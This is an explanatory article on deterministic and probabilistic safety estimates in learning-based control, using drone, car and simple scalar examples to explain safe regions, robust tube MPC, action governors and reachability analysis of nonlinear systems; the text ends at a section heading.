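# Deterministic and probabilistic safety estimates in learning-based control, and why the deterministic ones are mostly confined to linear systems

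## What a safety estimate says, and the claim about linear systems

Learning-based control uses measured data to improve how a machine controls itself. It combines machine learning with control theory, the mathematics of using feedback to keep aircraft, robots and industrial plants on course. One of its main tools is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. A bad attempt is harmless in a simulator but can wreck a real drone or injure someone, so the learner needs a safety estimate to identify which situations are safe.

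A deterministic safety estimate labels each situation safe or unsafe, while a probabilistic one assigns it a probability between 0 and 1. Many researchers have moved from deterministic to probabilistic estimates, and a common explanation is that deterministic estimates take too much computation for anything but linear systems, the simplest class of mathematical models.

### A drone learning to fly

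*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a small experiment that has all the parts of the problem. A quadrotor (a helicopter with four rotors) learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground. An on-board controller handled the sideways balance, so two numbers, altitude and vertical speed, were enough to describe the vehicle at any moment. Those numbers are the state. The input is the thrust command to the motors, from 0 to 1, and the policy is the rule for choosing the input from the state. Learning means changing the policy between and during flights. The constraints were a floor at 0 metres and a ceiling at 2.8 metres.

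The model of the vehicle has two lines:

- rate of change of altitude = vertical speed
- rate of change of vertical speed = k·u − 9.8 + k₀ + d(x)

Here u is the thrust command, 9.8 is gravity in metres per second squared, and k and k₀ are constants the team measured by running the motors with the vehicle on a scale. The last term, d(x), accounts for every force the rest of the formula leaves out, and it may vary with the state x. The system learns d from flight data by subtracting the acceleration the rest of the formula predicts from the measured acceleration. The error that remains after learning is called the model error. Control engineers usually add it to outside forces such as wind, call the sum the disturbance, and assume that its size stays below some limit, called the disturbance bound.

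### The safe region

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that when inputs have limits, there can be states inside the constraints from which every permitted input eventually leads to a violation. The drone can be in such a state. Suppose, for illustration, that full thrust gives it a net upward acceleration of 9.8 m/s². If it is falling at speed v, it then needs v²/19.6 metres to stop, which is 0.82 metres at 4 m/s. At an altitude of half a metre and a falling speed of 4 m/s, it is inside the constraints but certain to crash.

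The controller therefore needs a set of states in which it can keep the system, and checking the constraints alone does not identify one. A set is forward invariant under a policy if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. It is control-invariant if at least one permitted policy makes it forward invariant. A safe region is a control-invariant set that lies inside the constraints, together with a known controller that keeps the system in that set.

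For the drone, one can write down the largest such region by hand. When the drone falls at speed v, its altitude must be at least v²/19.6. When it rises at speed v, with the motors off and gravity slowing it, its altitude must be at most 2.8 − v²/19.6. If the model is exact, every state between those two curves is safe. If a disturbance of up to 2 m/s² can act in either direction, the drone can brake at only 7.8 m/s² in the worst case, and stopping from 4 m/s takes 1.03 metres. A drone at 0.9 metres and falling at 4 m/s is therefore safe under the exact model but not under this disturbance bound. Fisac and colleagues define their safe region in this robust sense, as the largest set inside the constraints in which some controller can keep the system despite any disturbance within the bound.

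Another way to construct a safe region is based on stability. It uses a fixed controller that returns the system to a resting state, such as hovering, from nearby states. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to that resting state under this controller. A closed, forward-invariant subset of this region that contains the resting state can serve as the safe region. A drone could still hit the floor while converging to hovering, so if there are walls or floors to avoid, the designer has to add those constraints separately.

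The term "safe set" means different things in different papers, which can mislead readers. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) uses it only for an invariant set inside the constraints. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the whole constraint set, including states from which a violation is unavoidable.

### Handing over to a backup controller

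Fisac and colleagues compute a function V(x), which is the smallest margin to the constraints that the drone will ever have if it starts at x, under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance. The safe region is the set where V is zero or more. While V is positive, the learned policy flies the drone. When V reaches zero, a backup controller takes over and applies the input that raises V fastest against the worst disturbance. Because the drone's trajectory is continuous, it cannot leave the region without crossing the boundary, so the backup controller only needs to intervene there, and the learned policy can apply any input, even a poor one, in the rest of the region.

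A component that makes this switch is called a supervisor. The broader term "safety filter" also covers components that adjust the learned input to the nearest acceptable one instead of replacing it outright.

Some filters compute a safety label only for the current state, each time they need one, instead of mapping the whole safe region. In model predictive shielding, one of three methods that Kim and colleagues compare, the filter simulates the learned policy for one control interval and then the backup policy for a fixed time. If the simulated path stays inside the constraints and ends in a small set where the backup policy is known to keep the system forever, the filter allows the learned input. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

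Restricting the learner's choices can also make a filter unnecessary. In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), a hovering quadcopter picks from a predefined family of controllers. Each controller keeps the same set forward invariant, so no choice can take the quadcopter out of that set. But the learner can never find a policy outside the family.

### What the label "unsafe" means

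A deterministic estimate labels a state x "safe" if the calculation proves that some controller would keep the system within its constraints at all future times, for every disturbance within the bound. This guarantee holds only if the bound is correct. If the calculation finds no such proof, the estimate labels the state "unsafe", which usually means only that its safety is unproven.

A safety estimate can exclude a safe state for several reasons. The disturbance bound may be larger than the real disturbance. The algorithm may compute a smaller region than the true one, because a simpler shape takes less computation. Or the backup controller may fail in a state where another controller could keep the system safe. For example, a drone heading for a pillar may be too close to stop but still able to swerve. If its backup controller brakes in a straight line, model predictive shielding will reject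 the learned policy's swerve, because braking one interval from now would still end in a collision. A related method called gatekeeper also checks later switching times. It simulates the swerve followed by braking, and because the simulated drone avoids the pillar, it lets the learned policy continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the learned policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more.

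Engineers call an estimate conservative when it marks safe states as unsafe. This error doesn't make the system less safe, but it can limit learning, because a learner confined to a small region may never visit the states it needs to find a better policy. The opposite error is to assume a bound smaller than the real disturbance, which invalidates the safety proof.

### Three things a "probability of safety" can mean

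A probabilistic estimate gives the probability that a state or a run is safe, or a region and the probability that the region is safe. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write the requirement as a chance constraint, which requires the probability of meeting a given constraint to be at least p. At p = 1 this becomes the ordinary hard constraint, so in theory a deterministic estimate is a special case of a probabilistic one.

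The scale leaves out time, and a safety probability is useful only if it comes with a time horizon. Brunke and colleagues state their constraint for each time step. If a drone has a 99 per cent chance of staying within its limits at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of staying within them for 100 steps is about 37 per cent. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) includes a horizon in the definition of its sets. From every state in such a set, the learner can choose actions that keep it safe with high probability over a prescribed time.

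It also hides what is random, and here the literature uses one word for at least three different things.

Even if the model is exact, unpredictable wind can make two flights from the same state under the same policy end differently. The probability of safety is then the share of possible gust sequences that the drone survives. If the gusts follow a bell curve, no finite bound covers them all, and a strict worst-case calculation may find no safe state. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) starts from this problem. It argues that most earlier designs assume disturbances with known bounds, which rarely holds in practice and leads to overly cautious behaviour.

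**Confidence in a learned model.** Fisac and colleagues assume no randomness in the drone and treat the missing force d(x) as a fixed function that the controller does not know. They model it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted value and a standard deviation for d at every state. From these they take an interval wide enough to contain d(x) with probability p (for one force and p = 0.95, the prediction plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations). Data from more flights narrows this interval, whereas more data does not reduce the randomness of wind. The probability p applies to each state separately. The probability that the intervals are right at every state along the boundary of the safe region is usually lower.

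An engineer can start a thousand flights from randomly drawn states, count 990 without a crash, and report a safety frequency of 0.99. This requires no model of the disturbance, but the figure depends on how the starting states were drawn. It also may not be the probability of safety from any single state. In a simulator without randomness, each state either leads to a crash or does not, so 0.99 means that 99% of the sampled states did not lead to a crash.

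An estimate can mix these meanings, so a reader who sees "safe with probability 0.95" needs to know which ones apply. If the figure expresses confidence in a model, it can mean that there is a 95 per cent chance the drone will be safe on every flight and a 5 per cent chance it will crash on every flight. If it is a rate per flight, the drone will crash on about one flight in twenty.

### From a number back to a decision

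However the estimate is interpreted, the system must send the motors a single input, so the designer picks a threshold, say 0.9. The learned policy keeps control while the estimate is above the threshold. Otherwise the backup controller takes over, just as it does at the edge of a deterministic safe region. Fisac and colleagues combine both tests, letting the learned policy fly only while V(x) is positive and the current confidence in the model at x exceeds a set level.

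The method uses the probability p only to set the intervals for d(x). It then computes V with an ordinary worst-case calculation, taking the intervals as the disturbance bound. A p close to 1 gives wide intervals and a small, possibly empty, safe region, while a lower p gives a larger region that later measurements are more likely to contradict.

The final switch is thus the same for both kinds of estimate, but the estimates differ in what the designer must assume (a bound, a distribution, or a supply of representative runs) and what the computer must calculate. A probability also contains some information that a label does not, so the designer can raise the threshold for a doubtful model without repeating the whole calculation.

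### The claim of 2021

The claim about linear systems comes from *Learning a Low-dimensional Representation of a Safe Region for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Oguz and colleagues, 2020; accepted by a journal in 2021). In a linear system, the next state is a fixed matrix times the current state, plus a second fixed matrix times the input, plus a disturbance. All other systems are nonlinear, including a drone that can tilt.

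The paper claims that methods with deterministic estimates are "limited by computational efficiency" and so "usually only applicable to linear systems". It also says that their performance depends strongly on the accuracy of the learned model, and that probabilistic estimates relax the demands on the model and extend safe learning to nonlinear systems. As examples of deterministic methods, it cites Zanon and Gros, who predict the worst case within a bounded model error, and Li and colleagues, who correct an input when they predict danger.

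The paper makes these claims in its review of related work, to motivate a new method, and gives no proof or measurement to support them. But Brunke and colleagues expressed a similar view in the same year, writing that robust control, the design of controllers for disturbances with a bound fixed in advance, was "largely limited" to linear systems whose matrices do not change over time.

The same passage also limits the third part. Zhou and colleagues name two probabilistic methods that work on nonlinear systems. Fisac and colleagues find the safe region by solving a partial differential equation, while Berkenkamp and colleagues sample the state space. Both methods suffer from the curse of dimensionality, meaning that the computation required grows explosively as the number of state variables increases. Gaussian processes add another difficulty, because a complicated system with many state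 variables requires a great deal of data and sound assumptions about its unknown part. Fisac and colleagues had acknowledged this in their paper and kept to problems with few dimensions.

Zhou and colleagues call a system high-dimensional when its state has more than six variables, and they test their method on a simulated quadcopter with twelve. The method handles this many variables by estimating safety from a two-dimensional summary of the state. They acknowledge that the result still depends on how closely the simulation matches the real vehicle.

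The claim therefore combines two obstacles, nonlinearity and dimension, which sorting methods into deterministic and probabilistic does not separate. The method of Fisac and colleagues counts as probabilistic in this scheme, but its core is a worst-case calculation that accepts nonlinear dynamics and becomes computationally impractical as the number of state variables grows. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats the two obstacles separately. A grid over the state space grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For a filter that plans a backup trajectory at every step, the difficulty depends on the form of the dynamics. If the dynamics are linear and the constraints flat-sided, planning is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. Nonlinear dynamics make it a nonconvex problem,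 in which a solver can get stuck on a poor answer or find none.

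## Computing a deterministic estimate for a linear system

For a linear system, planning under uncertainty is a quadratic program only because an earlier calculation accounts for the uncertainty, so the planning problem contains none. The standard method is robust model predictive control. At each step, a model predictive controller plans a sequence of inputs over a fixed number of steps (the horizon), applies the first input, and plans again from the new state. In the robust version, the plan must satisfy the constraints for every disturbance within the bound. The most common design surrounds the planned path with a margin called a tube, wide enough to contain every path the real system could take.

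### The calculation, step by step

One example is a system whose state is a single number x and whose next state is x' = a·x + u, where u is the input. An engineer has estimated from data that a = 1.2 and knows that the true value is within 0.1 of this. The constraint is that x must stay between −1 and 1. Without control, x grows by about a fifth at every step, so it soon breaks the constraint.

The first step is to fold all the uncertainty into one bounded term. The real next state differs from the predicted one by (a − 1.2)·x, which is at most 0.1 in size as long as x is inside the constraint. Call this difference w:

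- x' = 1.2x + u + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1

If wind could add another 0.05, the bound would be 0.15. The bound on w relies on the state satisfying the constraint that the controller is supposed to enforce. This is not circular, because the argument goes one step at a time. The present state is inside the constraint, so the error in this step is within the bound. The calculation then shows that the next state is also inside the constraint, and the same reasoning applies to the following step.

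Next, the engineer splits the state into a planned part z and an error part e, so that x = z + e. The input also has two parts, u = v − 0.7e, where v is the planned input and −0.7e is a correction that pushes the real state back towards the plan. The system then separates into two:

- z' = 1.2z + v
- e' = 0.5e + w

Adding the two lines gives back the original system, a property of linear systems called superposition. The plan appears only in the first line and the disturbance only in the second.

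The engineer can now bound the error without knowing the plan. The error starts at zero because the controller measures the present state. It is at most 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and it never exceeds 0.2. Without the correction, the error would follow e' = 1.2e + w and could reach 2.6 after ten steps, which is wider than the whole permitted range. When the state has several components, the possible errors form a set instead of an interval. Each step multiplies the old set by a matrix and adds the disturbance set. Adding two sets means taking every sum of a point from one and a point from the other.

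Since x must stay within 1 and the error e can reach 0.2, the plan must eventually keep z within 0.8. In the first few steps the error has had less time to grow, so the limits are looser, at 0.9, then 0.85, then 0.825.

As in model predictive shielding, the plan must end in a terminal set, a small safe region with its own simple controller, so that no violation can occur after the last planned step. In this example the controller can be u = −0.7x, because it takes any state within 1 of zero to a state within 0.6, even with the worst disturbance. Once the margin for the error is subtracted, the terminal set for the plan is again every state within 0.8 of zero.

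The controller then chooses the planned inputs that minimise a quadratic cost, subject to linear equations and inequalities. If this quadratic program has a solution, the current state counts as safe for all future time, because a feasible plan at one step guarantees a feasible plan at the next. This property is called recursive feasibility. To build the next plan, the controller can drop the first input of the old one, correct the rest for the disturbance that has just occurred, and append one input from the terminal controller.

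### How close the label comes to the truth

With no limit on u, every permitted state is safe, because the input u = −1.2x brings it to within 0.1 of zero. To make the example harder, suppose that u can be at most 0.25 in either direction. The correction may eventually use up to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 of this, leaving only 0.11 for the plan. The terminal controller is also limited to 0.11, so the terminal set shrinks to the states within about 0.16 of zero.

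With a horizon of ten steps, the program now has a solution for every x up to about 0.69, and with twenty steps, up to 0.74. The true limit for this disturbance bound is 0.75, where the full input of 0.25 exactly cancels the growth of 0.15 plus the worst disturbance of 0.1. A longer horizon therefore makes the estimate less conservative but adds variables to each program.

### Why the linear case is cheap

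In a linear system, the error does not depend on the plan, so a computer can calculate the tube once, before the system runs, and use it for every plan. This is the largest saving in computation. In a nonlinear system, the same gust can have a large effect along one path and a small one along another, so the tube changes with the plan.

Multiplying a convex set by a matrix also keeps it convex, meaning that it still contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the disturbance set has flat sides, finding the margin for a constraint is a linear program, which is even easier to solve than a quadratic program. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, Zanon and Gros (2019) split this calculation into a small program for each constraint and each past disturbance, all of which a computer can solve in parallel.

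Finally, the planning program is convex, so a solver can prove that no plan exists. When a solver for a nonconvex problem fails to find a plan, the state may be unsafe, or the solver may have missed a plan that exists.

### Following whole sets of states

Linear structure also makes it easier to compute the reachable set under a fixed controller, meaning all states the system can be in after a given time. The amount of computation depends heavily on how the computer stores the set. A box in 20 dimensions has 40 sides but more than a million corners, so a method that tracks corners is already impractical.

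A zonotope is described by a centre and a list of vectors called generators, so the computer doesn't need to list its corners. It contains every point reached by adding to the centre each generator multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. To move a zonotope through a linear system, the computer multiplies the centre and each generator by the system's matrix. To add a disturbance set that is also a zonotope, it appends that set's generators to the list. The list grows at every step, so programs usually merge the small generators into a box from time to time, which makes the set slightly too large but never too small.

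*Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems* (Ghosh and Duggirala, 2021) uses a more general form called a star set, in which any stated condition can restrict the multipliers, not just the requirement that they lie between −1 and 1. As the system evolves, only the centre and the generators change, while the condition stays the same. Following a set with m generators therefore takes about as much computation as following m + 1 individual trajectories, although the set contains infinitely many states.

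The safety check often needs less than this. Checking whether a drone can hit the ceiling, for example, requires only the largest altitude in the set. A set's support function gives this largest value for any chosen direction. The support function of a sum of two sets is the sum of their support functions. For a set multiplied by a matrix, one evaluates the original set's support function in the direction multiplied by the matrix's transpose. The tube margin in the example is calculated this way, by adding 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on to reach 0.2.

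In 2019, Bak, Tran and Johnson reported a check of this general kind on an affine system (a linear system plus a constant term) with a billion state variables. Reaching that size depends on having a matrix that is mostly zeros, starting states that vary in few directions, and a safety condition that involves few combinations of variables. Their method analyses a system whose behaviour is already fixed. Finding a safe region is harder because it also requires searching over possible inputs.

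### Learning inside a tube

Zanon and Gros's method is one of the two that Zhou and colleagues cite for their claim about linear systems. It takes the tube controller as the policy and uses reinforcement learning to tune the controller's parameters, including the cost function, the feedback gain (0.7 in the example) and the shape of the disturbance set. Learning may reshape the disturbance set only if the set still contains every error observed so far.

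To enforce this rule with less memory and computation, the controller stores the prediction errors instead of full records of states and inputs. It can also discard any error inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex set that contains them), because that error adds no new restriction. This works only if the model's matrices stay fixed. If learning changes them, each stored error changes by an amount that depends on the state and input when it was recorded, so the controller needs the full records to recompute the errors.

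A learner also has to try inputs other than the best ones it knows. Zanon and Gros allow this by keeping all the constraints of the planning program and adding a term to its objective that pulls the first input towards a randomly chosen value. The resulting input is random but still leaves a safe plan available. A linear predictive safety filter works on the same principle. It minimizes the distance between the first planned input and the input the learned policy proposes, so it passes a safe proposal unchanged and otherwise applies the nearest input for which it can find a safe plan.

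The first test was a simulated linear system with two state variables, position and speed, each limited to between −1 and 1. The true disturbance set was an octagon, which the controller had to approximate with a four-sided shape. When the target moved to the edge of the permitted range, learning reshaped the four-sided set to fit the octagon more closely on the side that mattered there. This reduced the margin at that edge by about 0.019, so the system could settle slightly closer to its target. Zanon and Gros did not directly use the convex hull of the observed errors, which had 28 sides, because with many sides the margins take more computation and the terminal set gains many inequalities. Even with four sides, recomputing the margins took about twice as long as solving the planning program, in code they had only partly optimised.

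The second test used a simulated industrial evaporator, a nonlinear system whose two state variables are a concentration and a pressure. Zanon and Gros approximated it with a linear model around its best steady operating point and treated the remaining nonlinearity as part of the disturbance. Learning ran for 10,000 samples, and the parameters had stopped changing by the end.

The method can run on a nonlinear system if a linear model fits it well enough, but the disturbance set will be larger and the label more conservative. Zanon and Gros warn that if the system is strongly nonlinear, the controller may perform poorly and may even be unsafe. They say they chose a linear model to keep the computation manageable, since nonlinear versions of robust model predictive control exist but usually take too much computation. On this point, Zhou and colleagues repeat what Zanon and Gros said about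 their own method.

### The robust action governor

The other method they cite, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), computes the safe region in advance for a linear system with a bounded disturbance and a list of flat-sided forbidden regions. The permitted states need not form a convex set, so the method can represent obstacles that a vehicle may pass on either side.

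The calculation works backwards from the set of forbidden states. It finds all states from which, whatever the input, some disturbance within the bound leads into the forbidden set in one step. It adds these states to the set and repeats. The states still outside the set in the limit form the largest possible safe region. During operation, the governor chooses the input closest to the learner's proposal that keeps the next state in the safe region for every disturbance within the bound.

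In the scalar example with the input limit of 0.25, the first repetition of the backward calculation rules out every state above 0.958, the second every state above 0.924, and the tenth every state above 0.79. It would take infinitely many repetitions to reach the true limit of 0.75. The tube approaches that limit from below, so a short horizon labels some safe states unsafe, whereas the backward calculation approaches it from above and can label unsafe states safe if it stops too soon. If a state remains after ten repetitions, this only proves that the system can avoid a violation for ten steps from that state. For some systems the set stops changing after finitely many repetitions, and then the result is exact.

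Li and colleagues tested the governor on a simulated car that follows another car. The state consists of the gap, the relative speed and the follower's own speed. The follower sets its acceleration every half second, up to 3 m/s² in either direction. The disturbance is the lead car's acceleration, with a bound of 1.5 m/s² taken from a standard city driving cycle. The constraint requires a headway between 1 and 2 seconds, where headway is the gap divided by the follower's speed, or by 5 m/s if the follower is slower than that.

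Over 20 training experiments, the learner with the governor never violated the constraint. Without the governor, the learner violated it often at first and occasionally after training. The early violations were partly due to its starting policy, which aimed for a headway of 2.5 seconds, outside the permitted range. The researchers stopped the backward calculation after ten repetitions. The car in front followed speeds from the same driving cycle that had supplied the bound, so the results support the method for this kind of traffic. The experiments didn't include emergency braking, which is far harder than 1.5 m/s².

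Choosing the input took about 30 milliseconds on average, well within the half second available. The program is harder to solve than the tube's quadratic program because the safe region is not convex. For each excluded shape, the solver uses binary variables to choose which side the next state should lie beyond. In the worst case, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of excluded shapes.

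### Beyond a single linear model

A later version of the governor handles systems that follow different linear rules in different parts of the state space. These piecewise affine models can approximate many nonlinear systems. *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies this version to a mass on a spring that must slow down before it reaches the end of its travel. The spring's stiffness drops to a lower value more than 1.75 metres from its rest position in either direction, which gives three regions with different rules.

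The extension also uses flat-sided sets, but more of them. At every repetition, each combination of a model region and a piece of the previous safe set can produce a new piece. If each combination produced exactly one, a safe set that started as a single piece would have 59,049 pieces after ten repetitions with a three-region model. In practice many combinations are empty, but the method doesn't guarantee that the number of pieces stays small. To avoid solving the resulting program while the system runs, the researchers also trained a neural network to imitate the governor's choices, but they acknowledge that the network can violate the constraints.

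*Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor* (2022) goes further in theory, with results for general discrete-time systems. However, its tailored procedures for computing the governor cover only linear systems and systems with finitely many states and actions.

### What remains hard for linear systems

Writing down the exact largest safe region can be impractical even for one linear model. If the controller is fixed, as in the tube's terminal set, each repetition adds one more copy of the constraints, and for a stable system the process ends after finitely many steps. If the controller can choose its input, each repetition must find the states for which some suitable input exists. The textbook method for removing one input variable from a list of m inequalities can produce up to m²/4 new ones. Starting from 20, the list could grow to 100, then 2,500, then more than 1.5 million.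 Most of these are usually redundant, but finding out which ones takes computation too. The car in the governor's first test had only three state variables, and Li and colleagues left larger systems to future work.

The tube method avoids this growth because it never computes the region explicitly. It solves one optimization problem for the current state, and the size of that problem grows only moderately with the number of state variables. The drawback is that the designer cannot inspect the safe region beforehand.

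The other difficulty is an uncertain matrix. In the scalar example, the uncertainty lies in the coefficient a, which multiplies the state. Without the bound of 0.1, the error would follow

- e' = (a − 0.7)·e + (a − 1.2)·z

The plan z now appears in the equation for the error, so the two parts no longer separate. The engineer can restore superposition only by replacing the terms that contain the unknown part of a with their largest possible size. This discards the fact that the model error is proportional to x and so shrinks to zero as x does. Under the feedback u = −0.7x, the true system multiplies x by a factor between 0.4 and 0.6 at every step, so x converges to zero. The calculation with a fixed bound guarantees only that x stays within 0.2 of zero.

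The loss also affects the label. With the input limit of 0.25, the fixed bound gives a safe region that ends at 0.75. With the true range of coefficients, the region extends to 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83, in the worst case of a = 1.3. The 2022 version of the governor can recover this difference. For a given state and input, the next state depends linearly on the uncertain coefficients, so Li and colleagues need to check only the extreme matrices, here a = 1.1 and a = 1.3. If both lead into the same convex set, so does every value in between.

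This shortcut works for one step at a time. Over several steps, the unknown coefficient a is multiplied by itself. Without control, a starting state of 1 grows in ten steps to 2.6 if a is 1.1 and to 13.8 if a is 1.3. If a is 1.2, halfway between those values, the state reaches 6.2, which is below the midpoint of 8.2. The system is linear in its state but not in its unknown coefficient. Ghosh and Duggirala report that existing methods for such systems give sets that are too large to be useful or take too long to reach the required precision.

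They respond by giving up the deterministic guarantee. In one of their two methods, they draw sample matrices from an assumed distribution, compute the reachable set for each, and build a candidate set around the results. A statistical test then checks whether the candidate contains the reachable sets for at least a chosen fraction of possible matrices. The user can accept a weaker guarantee to reduce computation. The amount of computation required had thus led researchers from deterministic to probabilistic estimates even for linear systems, when the matrix itself was uncertain.

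## Following sets of states through nonlinear dynamics

The calculations for linear systems rely on straight lines staying straight. If the possible states fill a line segment now, linear dynamics take them to another line segment at the next step, while nonlinear dynamics bend the segment into a curve.

Suppose a car drives ten metres in a straight line, and its heading is known only to be within 30 degrees of north. The interval of possible headings is convex, but the car's possible end positions form an arc, which is not convex. The smallest convex set containing the arc also includes the point nine metres due north, where the car cannot be. A program that stores sets as boxes or zonotopes, which are always convex, has to include such points and carry them into the next step.

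*Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) notes that computing an exact reachable set would in general require infinitely many trajectories. Programs therefore compute an over-approximation, a larger set that certainly contains the true one. If the larger set avoids every forbidden state, the system is safe. If it includes one, the result is inconclusive, because the true set may still avoid them all. A safety filter then has to treat the starting states as unsafe.

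According to Liu and colleagues, methods that follow sets of states either apply only to special classes of systems or give overly conservative results. Zhou and colleagues say the problem is computation, but the two problems are closely related, because more computation can often make the set tighter.

### One step of conservative linearisation

Althoff, Stursberg and Buss published conservative linearisation in 2008. This method replaces the system with a linear approximation at the centre of the current set. It then bounds the approximation error over the whole set and treats that error as a disturbance, so that the methods for linear systems apply. Buss also co-wrote the 2021 claim about linear systems.

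Suppose a system has one state variable, follows the rule x' = 0.5x − x³, and starts anywhere between −1 and 1. The best linear approximation at zero is 0.5x, which maps the starting interval to [−0.5, 0.5]. The remainder, −x³, lies in [−1, 1]. Adding the two intervals gives [−1.5, 1.5].

The true set runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the result is three times as wide as it should be. The addition combines the largest linear part with the largest remainder, which occur at different states. The linear part reaches 0.5 at x = 1, where the remainder is −1, and the remainder reaches 1 at x = −1, where the linear part is −0.5.

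For a system with several state variables, a matrix of first derivatives replaces the number 0.5, and the program usually bounds the remainder using second derivatives. In continuous time, the bound must also cover every state the system passes through during the step, and those states depend on the remainder. The program therefore starts with a trial bound, uses it to compute the set of these states, and checks that the remainder over that set stays within the bound. If not, the program tries a larger bound or a shorter time step.

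### How the excess feeds on itself

The next step starts from this set, which is already too wide. In the example, an interval that extends r on either side of zero becomes one that extends 0.5r + r³. Over three steps, r grows from 1 to 1.5, 4.1 and then 72, while the true set shrinks toward zero, from 1 to 0.5, 0.14 and then 0.07.

If the starting interval extends only 0.6 on either side, the same calculation gives 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26, which correctly shows the system settling. Above a threshold of about 0.71, the remainder adds more than the linear part removes, so the program can fail on a safe system just because the starting set is large.

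ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition in which developers run their verification programs on shared benchmark problems, includes a test of this effect. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) describe an enzyme model with seven state variables that each program had to follow for 20 time units, from starting boxes of three sizes. When the starting box became ten times wider, the final enclosure computed by DynIbex became about 200 times wider in the variable the organisers measured, and the program's run time rose from 12 to 1,820 seconds. CORA, which Althoff helps to develop, used linearisation for the two smaller boxes but needed a polynomial approximation of the dynamics for the largest, and its run time rose from 9 to 248 seconds.

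### Splitting the set

The usual remedy is to cut the set into pieces and follow each one separately. If the program cuts the interval from −1 to 1 at zero and linearises each half at its own centre, the two results run from −0.5 to 0.25 and from −0.25 to 0.5, and together they give exactly the true set. For most smooth systems, the remainder shrinks roughly with the square of the set's width, so halving the width cuts the remainder by about three quarters.

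Splitting produces many more boxes when there are more state variables. Halving a 12-dimensional box along every axis gives 4,096 boxes, and halving each of those the same way gives almost 17 million. Programs therefore try to cut only along the axes that matter most. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, of which only the three positions and three speeds were uncertain at the start. The program CROWN-Reach cut each position range into eight parts and one speed range into two. It took 3,466 seconds to verify five seconds of flight, even though it processed the resulting 1,024 boxes in parallel.

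Splitting alone may not be enough. Another benchmark has two oscillators coupled by a force of uncertain strength. CORA's developers split the starting set into 13 pieces and also placed two artificial surfaces across the flow to shrink the set. Without these surfaces, they expected the set to "explode in size". A third program, Ariadne, did not finish in a reasonable time because it would have needed too many splits. Geretti and colleagues list a run time of 571 seconds for CORA but also write that numerical problems kept CORA from finishing in a reasonable time, so it is unclear whether it succeeded.

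### Taylor models

Conservative linearisation loses precision when it turns the remainder into an interval, because the interval no longer records which remainder belongs to which state. A Taylor model preserves more of this information by describing the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval that bounds what the polynomial leaves out.

In the example, call the starting state s. After one step, the Taylor model is 0.5s − s³ with no interval at all, and its range is exactly −0.5 to 0.5. After two steps, the polynomial is

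- 0.25s − 0.625s³ + 0.75s⁵ − 1.5s⁷ + s⁹

The polynomial's degree triples at every step, so the program has to drop the higher terms and add a bound on them to the interval. If it keeps terms up to degree three and bounds the others one by one, the interval extends 3.25 on either side when s can reach 1, but less than 0.04 when s can only reach 0.5. Taylor models therefore also work best for small starting sets. The program must also bound the polynomial as a whole, because bounding all five terms separately would give 4.1, the same as linearisation.

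The number of coefficients also grows quickly. A polynomial in 12 variables has up to 455 coefficients at degree three and up to 6,188 at degree five, and the program needs one such polynomial for each of the 12 state variables.

For systems in continuous time, the polynomial also contains time as a variable. JuliaReach, another program in the competition, first computes such a polynomial without any guarantee and uses its last terms to choose a time step. It then repeats the calculation with intervals as coefficients to get a candidate bound on the error. To check the bound, it inserts the polynomial plus the bound into the integral form of the differential equation. If the result lies inside the set given by the polynomial plus the bound, the true solution does too. Otherwise, the program enlarges the bound or shortens the step.

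JuliaReach verified the coupled oscillators in 0.4 seconds. It took about one second for each of the three boxes in the enzyme model, and its final enclosure grew only in proportion to the starting box. These results do not show the advantage of curved sets, because JuliaReach's sets had flat sides at any one moment, like zonotopes. In all six nonlinear benchmarks that it solved, it used degrees of up to nine in time but kept only first-degree terms in the starting state.

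CORA does use curved sets, called polynomial zonotopes, for systems controlled by neural networks. These sets allow products and powers of the generators' multipliers. CORA used them to verify the quadrotor in 33 seconds.

### Planning with a nonlinear model

A predictive safety filter can avoid much of this work because it needs only one safe plan from the current state. The nonlinear version searches for the same kind of plan as the linear one, including a margin for disturbances, but the valid plans no longer form a convex set.

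The average of two valid plans is always valid with a linear model and convex constraints, but not necessarily with a nonlinear model. For example, one plan might drive a car ten metres at 30 degrees to the left of north, and another ten metres at 30 degrees to the right. Their average has a heading of due north and an end position 8.7 metres north of the start. But a car that drives ten metres due north ends up ten metres away, so the average does not satisfy the car's equations.

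A common way to solve such a problem is to linearise the model around a guessed plan, solve the resulting quadratic program, and repeat from the improved plan. The problem is not very large. A 20-step plan for a drone with 12 state variables and four inputs contains 320 numbers, and this count grows linearly with the number of state variables. However, the solver may fail to find a plan even when one exists, or may not finish before the next motor input is due.

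The safety guarantee can still hold despite this, because any valid plan is enough, even a suboptimal one, and the filter can check a plan by simulating it. If the solver finds no valid plan in time, the filter can follow the rest of its last valid plan and then switch to the terminal controller. A poor solver therefore makes the filter more conservative.

### Tubes without set propagation

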